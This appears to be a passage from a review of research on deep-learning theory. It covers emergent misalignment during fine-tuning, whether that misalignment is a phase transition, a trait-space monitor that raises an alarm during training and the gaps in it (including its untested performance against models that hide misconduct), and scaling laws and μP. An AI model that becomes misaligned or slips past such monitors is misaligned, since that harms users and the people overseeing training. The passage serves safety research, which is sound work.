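The distance between the two columns is 0.80. Alignment alone again gives 0.35, or 44% of the total. The share of short answers rises from 5% to 85%, so length alone gives 0.80, or 100% of the total. The percentages add to more than 100% because the two properties overlap. Sorting answers into broader groups can never increase the distance, so no order parameter can capture more than the total.

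Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in the experiment, and that it deteriorated after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A large change in a model's answers is therefore poor evidence of misconduct, and even a change that is small overall can be dangerous. If the total distance were 0.80, a 3% share would mean 2.4 percentage points more misaligned answers, which would be serious in a product with millions of users.

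### Phase transition or steep curve?

A peak in such a measure can appear without a phase transition. When Arnold and colleagues examined ordinary pretraining, some peaks came from single odd checkpoints, and the model then returned almost to its earlier behaviour. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found a similar peak in a trivial model that picks words by overall frequency. The words in that model do not influence one another, whereas a physical phase transition arises from interactions between many parts. Arnold and colleagues suggest calling this change a crossover.

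The scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. Many studies have a language model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if the rating is below 30. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15:

| Average rating | Answers rated below 30 |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average falls by 15 points each time, but the misaligned share barely changes at first and then rises sharply. This cannot explain the turn in the adapter, which involves no ratings.

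However, the turn has proved hard to reproduce. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice from Turner and colleagues' collection. They reproduced the misconduct and saw the cosine spike near step 200, but misconduct did not rise at that point. In later rounds of training, the cosine peaked many times, whether the model was getting better or worse.

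Rao and colleagues also looked for hysteresis, a dependence on history that is typical of first-order transitions. Water can stay liquid below 0 °C, while ice normally melts at 0 °C. They trained the model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first the model seemed to show strong hysteresis, because about 40 safe examples ended the misconduct and renewed training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the renewed training made the model misaligned again.

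Their study covers one model and mainly one subject, and it does not estimate how often the cosine would peak by chance, so it weakens the case for a universal turning point but does not rule out sharp turns in other runs. None of these studies tests whether the change gets sharper as the system grows, and finding the same turn in models of several sizes does not show this. For now, "steep curve" is the safer description. The share of misaligned answers is still a useful order parameter because it measures what developers want to prevent.

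### Larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein studied GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, then compared how the resulting versions completed 240 sentences. This comparison excludes any harm that comes from fine-tuning in general. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (the largest) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion weights), showed it in both of their training runs. Three others showed it in one run.

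The two open models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In its first run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 with no significant loss of alignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across all seven runs with misconduct, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment, though only 75% in one run of Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early.

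That conclusion is too optimistic for some kinds of data. All 12 open models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No stopping point preserved both alignment and 90% of the task. This test is partly circular, because the test sentences are about harm and safety, which are also the subject of the medical training. But it shows that the gap between learning the task and misbehaving depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data at least as well and stayed better aligned.

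The effect of size also depends on the data. With insecure code, misalignment increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of the models above 200 billion weights. But harmful advice also corrupts models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so a small model unaffected by insecure code may still be vulnerable to other data. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that initially better-aligned models deteriorated more. They interpret this as the erosion of existing alignment, but a model with a high initial score can also lose more points.

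### Warning signs during fine-tuning

Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient would suggest, so the gradient might give early warning of misconduct. Rao and colleagues, however, saw no clear peak apart from one near step 200 that they consider spurious. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* mentions another possible warning signal, a quantity modelled on heat capacity that detects critical slowing down, in which a system near a continuous phase transition recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. This signal may not appear if misalignment is a first-order transition or not a transition at all.

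The most thorough test of an alarm is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Before fine-tuning, the researchers found seven directions in a model's activity, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. Every ten training steps they measured how far the average activity h̄ had moved along each direction d:

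Δs = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · d

A statistical model then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%. The researchers calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on three new ones, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by this standard.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
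|---|---|---|
| All seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| The main pattern of change only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total change in activity | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The poor result for the training loss confirms that developers cannot rely on the curve they normally watch. The total change in activity is also insufficient. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on good sports advice moved one model's activity 72% as far as fine-tuning on bad sports advice did. Across all four models, however, the good advice produced at most 0.46% misaligned answers, compared with 7% to 26% for the bad advice.

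The alarm seldom came early, though. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it sounded before misconduct passed 6%. In 16 it sounded at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it sounded afterwards. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a lightweight way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they could equally count as early warnings.

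Such an alarm also needs recalibration when conditions change. One calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and still missed 16% after recalibration on that model. The alarm worked poorly on models that started out misaligned, and Nghiem and colleagues did not test models that deliberately hide their misconduct. Calibration also requires deliberately training models to misbehave, to supply dangerous examples.

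Companies that fine-tune a commercial model through its developer's service usually can't see the model's internal activity, so only the developer can monitor that activity during training. Schreiber and Goldstein note that OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints either, so they couldn't stop training GPT-4o early. They instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and preserved 98% of the task performance.

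## From small models to large ones: scaling laws and transferred settings

Most of the experiments so far used networks far smaller than a commercial language model. AI companies also settle most questions on small trial models, because a very large model is too expensive to train many times. A result from a small model is a reliable guide to a large one only if researchers know how the result changes with size. They know this fairly well for the loss and some training settings, but for little else.

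### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a power law that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on training it. As Weng notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Researchers find the other four numbers by fitting the formula to models they have trained.

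The loss falls predictably but slowly as weights are added. If α is 0.1, using ten times as many weights multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79, which removes about 21% of the excess loss due to limited size. Using a hundred times as many removes about 37%, and halving the term requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many.

The formula also helps developers decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. A developer with a hundred times the computation should therefore use ten times the weights and ten times the data.

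An earlier formula, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020, had no E. This matters when one extrapolates. Suppose the true loss is 1.7 + 0.5/N^0.3, with N in multiples of the smallest model, and somebody draws a pure power law through the two smallest models:

| Relative size | True loss | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
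| 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.53 |

No model can reach the last prediction, which is below 1.7. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, accepts that models improve with size and computation, but cautions that practitioners often know what works without a good theory of why.

### Where a power law can come from

In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), three Harvard physicists derive power laws in models simple enough to solve. The basic one is ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features and penalises large weights. As in a deep linear network, the task splits into modes. Suppose that the variation of the inputs along mode k falls as k^(−a), and that the mode's contribution to the target falls as k^(−(1+b)). With P training examples, the model learns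 roughly the first P modes. The error is then what the remaining modes contribute:

Σ k^(−(1+b)) over k > P ≈ P^(−b)/b

This is a power law in the number of examples. If b = 0.5, about 7.6% of the target remains unlearned after a hundred examples and 3.8% after four hundred. The result holds only if b is less than 2a and neither noise nor the penalty dominates.

The same calculation addresses an old puzzle, why models with more weights than examples need not overfit. On average, a model trained on a finite sample behaves like one trained on unlimited data with a larger penalty. If λ is the actual penalty and M the effective number of features in use, the larger one is

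κ = λ / (1 − M/P)

Physicists call this renormalisation, which means replacing a parameter with an effective value that absorbs random fluctuations, in this case those of the sample. If M is half of P, then κ = 2λ, and the error on new examples is (κ/λ)² = 4 times the training error. When there are more features than examples, κ stays above zero even if λ is zero, so the model is still biased towards simple fits.

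The models in this work have fixed or random features, so they describe lazy networks at best, and none is a language model. Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co*, which reported the work after its publication in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics*, therefore overstated the result with a headline declaring the riddle of AI language models solved. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Alexander Wei and colleagues that brings the theory closer to practice. The estimate of test error from training data accurately predicted scaling laws for regression on features taken from a pretrained network, although ordinary training had already produced those features.

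### Why nobody can yet calculate the exponents

Atanasov himself makes a more modest comparison, with Kepler, in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA*. Kepler found that a planet's orbital period grows as its distance from the sun to the power 1.5, so a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long. Newton's theory of gravity later explained why the exponent is 1.5. Language models have scaling laws like Kepler's, but no theory that explains their exponents.

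In the Harvard model, one can measure a and b before training because the features never change. A deep network forms its features during training, so the strengths of its modes depend partly on the process one wants to predict. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and training rule as well as the data, and that no framework can robustly predict them in realistic settings.

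Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore predict part of a language model's loss from superposition, the overlap between features that share too few dimensions, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. If a model represents all its features this way, the interference between them should fall as 1/m, where m is the model's width. In open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the measured exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Ten times the width would then leave 12% of this part of the loss instead of 10%. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu attributes another part of the loss to depth, because layers reduce error mainly by averaging, and the amount of data has its own exponent.

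### A solvable network that learns features

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) solves a network that does form its own features. A student network learns from a teacher that has the same architecture and random weights. The number of units per layer grows in proportion to the input dimension d, so the number of weights grows as d², and the number of training examples grows at the same rate. Barbier and colleagues chose this regime partly because large language models also have comparable numbers of weights and training tokens.

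They calculated the lowest error any learner could achieve with a given amount of data. With little data, even the best student's weights have no overlap with the teacher's. Beyond a critical amount, the student's units begin to specialise, each aligning with a unit of the teacher. In deeper networks, each layer has its own critical amount, and the first layers specialise before the later ones. Deeper teachers are also harder to learn.

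In one test with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, the best student had about 11,000 weights and outperformed a model with fixed random features and three times as many weights. But the researchers reached this optimum by starting the student close to the teacher's weights, which nobody could do in practice. Ordinary training can get stuck at worse solutions, depending on the teacher. The theory describes only trained networks and doesn't cover how they learn.

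The paper appeared in *Physical Review X* in July 2026. One of its authors, Rudy Skerk, told Primorski dnevnik, a Slovene newspaper in Trieste, that the group had worked out how much data a certain type of network needs to perform well. The restriction to one type of network is important because a random teacher produces data with none of the structure of language.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

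Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Developers want to tune these on a small model and reuse them on a large one. This fails with ordinary settings because the best learning rate falls as the model gets wider.

This is because each hidden unit receives a sum with one term for every unit in the layer below. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as the square root of the width. With 16 times as many units, the sum is four times as large, and dividing the starting weights by four returns it to its original size.

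The changes made by training do not cancel. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the activity that the weight multiplies, so all the changes push the sum in the same direction. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the activities are around 1, one step changes the sum by about the width times η:

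| Width | Learning rate in hidden layers | Change in a unit's sum per step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | About 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.004 | About 16 |
| 4,096 | 0.00025 | About 1 |

A rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one lurch. Dividing it by 16 restores the original effect.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, builds such corrections into the network. It writes each learning rate as

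η = η₀ × width^c

and fixes the exponent c separately for each kind of layer. For hidden layers trained with Adam, c is −1. For the first layer it is 0, because the number of inputs does not depend on the width. Developers tune only η₀, whose best value stays nearly the same at every width while the rate actually applied falls from 0.004 to 0.00025.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scheme but barely changed under μP. In an interview with Imbue, which funds his research, Jamie Simon compares the method to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size. He also says from memory that developers used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

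Similar rules cover batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. If the batch is four times larger, the learning rate should be four times larger for plain gradient descent but, according to the theory, only twice as large for Adam and related methods.

### The infinite-width limit

Yang and Hu derived μP by asking which exponents keep training well behaved as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, individual units no longer matter, so a theory needs to track only their distribution. Every choice of exponents that keeps training stable and lets the network learn leads to either lazy or rich learning, and μP leads to rich learning.

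This reasoning does not fully explain why the method works so well. The width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset, and the limit alone does not determine how wide a network must be before its best settings stop changing. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a few quantities control the best settings and stabilize quickly as width grows. Depth has two candidate limits, and it is unclear which matters more.

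Many theorists assume that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model with a coarse grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, a larger network is mostly a more accurate version of a smaller one. Finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute it. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed dataset perfectly, so it has no scaling law across model sizes. A theory of scaling laws therefore probably has to let the network and the dataset grow together, as Barbier and colleagues do.

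### Similar behaviour in different networks

Simon and colleagues count μP among five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is coming. The other four are solvable models such as deep linear networks, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

Scaling laws are the best-known empirical laws, but there are others. In a direction where the loss has curvature μ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ημ. If η = 0.1, the network becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η = 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, so the network swings from side to side and settles, while at 21 it is −1.1 and the swings grow. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, their largest curvature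 rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. They saw this in three architectures and at several learning rates. Later work explained that the curvature stops rising because the growing swings push the network towards flatter regions. It is still unclear why the curvature rises at all in realistic networks.

Physicists call behaviour universal if it does not depend on a system's details. For example, some fluids and magnets follow the same power laws near their critical points, although their parts have little in common. Some behaviour of neural networks seems similar. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same starting noise. The representations in language models become more similar to those in vision models as the language models improve.

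The evidence does not establish that large models all converge on the same representations. If they did, a mechanism found in one would probably exist in the others. Similarity between representations can be measured in many ways, and Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on the measure. Two models can also have very similar overall geometry but differ in the few directions that matter for a particular kind of misconduct.

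### Objections to the idea of a theory

Simon and colleagues answer several objections, including the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is fair, but it shows only that past failure is weak evidence against the possibility of a theory.

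Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. The theorists concede that working up to such models will take a long time, but point out that theories of small parts are already useful. μP supports this point, because people can use it to choose a transformer's learning rate without understanding what the transformer computes.

Some sceptics expect AI systems to work out how AI functions before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs, with AI's help. They also argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The second argument is stronger because it holds no matter who discovers the theory.

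They have less to offer on natural data. In reply to critics who say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks, they agree that it needs both and list a theory of data as an open problem. The solvable models replace real data with a few exponents or a random teacher. Nobody knows which measurements would summarise a collection of books and web pages well enough to predict what a network learns from it. Mainali (2026), writing for a team that uses statistical physics to support AI safety, also says in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* that no general theory yet explains which features a nonlinear network learns.

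The most important objection for safety is that a theory of loss and weights may never explain a model's behaviour, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues reply that the physics, biology and psychology of networks are all necessary and that interpretability can connect them. But that connection does not exist yet, and the success of scaling laws does not provide it. The loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a million decides whether a model goes along with a dangerous request, and that the token's probability rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, which lowers the average by only 0.0000045. A scaling law could therefore fit the average loss almost perfectly without revealing the change in behaviour.

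Du and colleagues found that loss predicts some abilities. But on longer sums, models of the same size could do well or badly depending only on their random seed, and a forecast of the average loss would not have shown which ones would do well.

### What this means for safety claims from toy models

A single counterexample from a small model can refute a general claim, without any scaling law. For example, the image generators that could draw a blue circle before ordinary prompts produced one show that a failed prompt does not prove that an ability is absent.

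A claim that something is safe below a certain threshold is different, because the threshold may change as the model grows. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times as wide, it needed about 1,024 Markov chains instead of 64 before it inferred rules from its prompt. Applying the figure of 64 to the wider model would be the same mistake as keeping the learning rate at 0.004. If the number of chains grows with the square of the width, a model 16 times as wide as the first would need about 16,000. Two model sizes are too few to establish this rule, but a measurement at a third size would test it.

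Researchers can't extrapolate an effect from small models if it appears only in large ones. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only two open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. A series of experiments on much smaller models might have found no misalignment at any size, wrongly suggesting that larger models would be safe too.

Safety researchers who work with toy models could adopt the procedure developers use to predict loss. They would measure the effect they are studying at several model sizes, publish a prediction for a larger model, and only then train it. They would also have to adjust the learning rate for width. If they trained all the models at the same rate, the widest would take far larger effective steps than the narrowest, and a change in behaviour that looked like an effect of size might come from a badly chosen learning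 rate.
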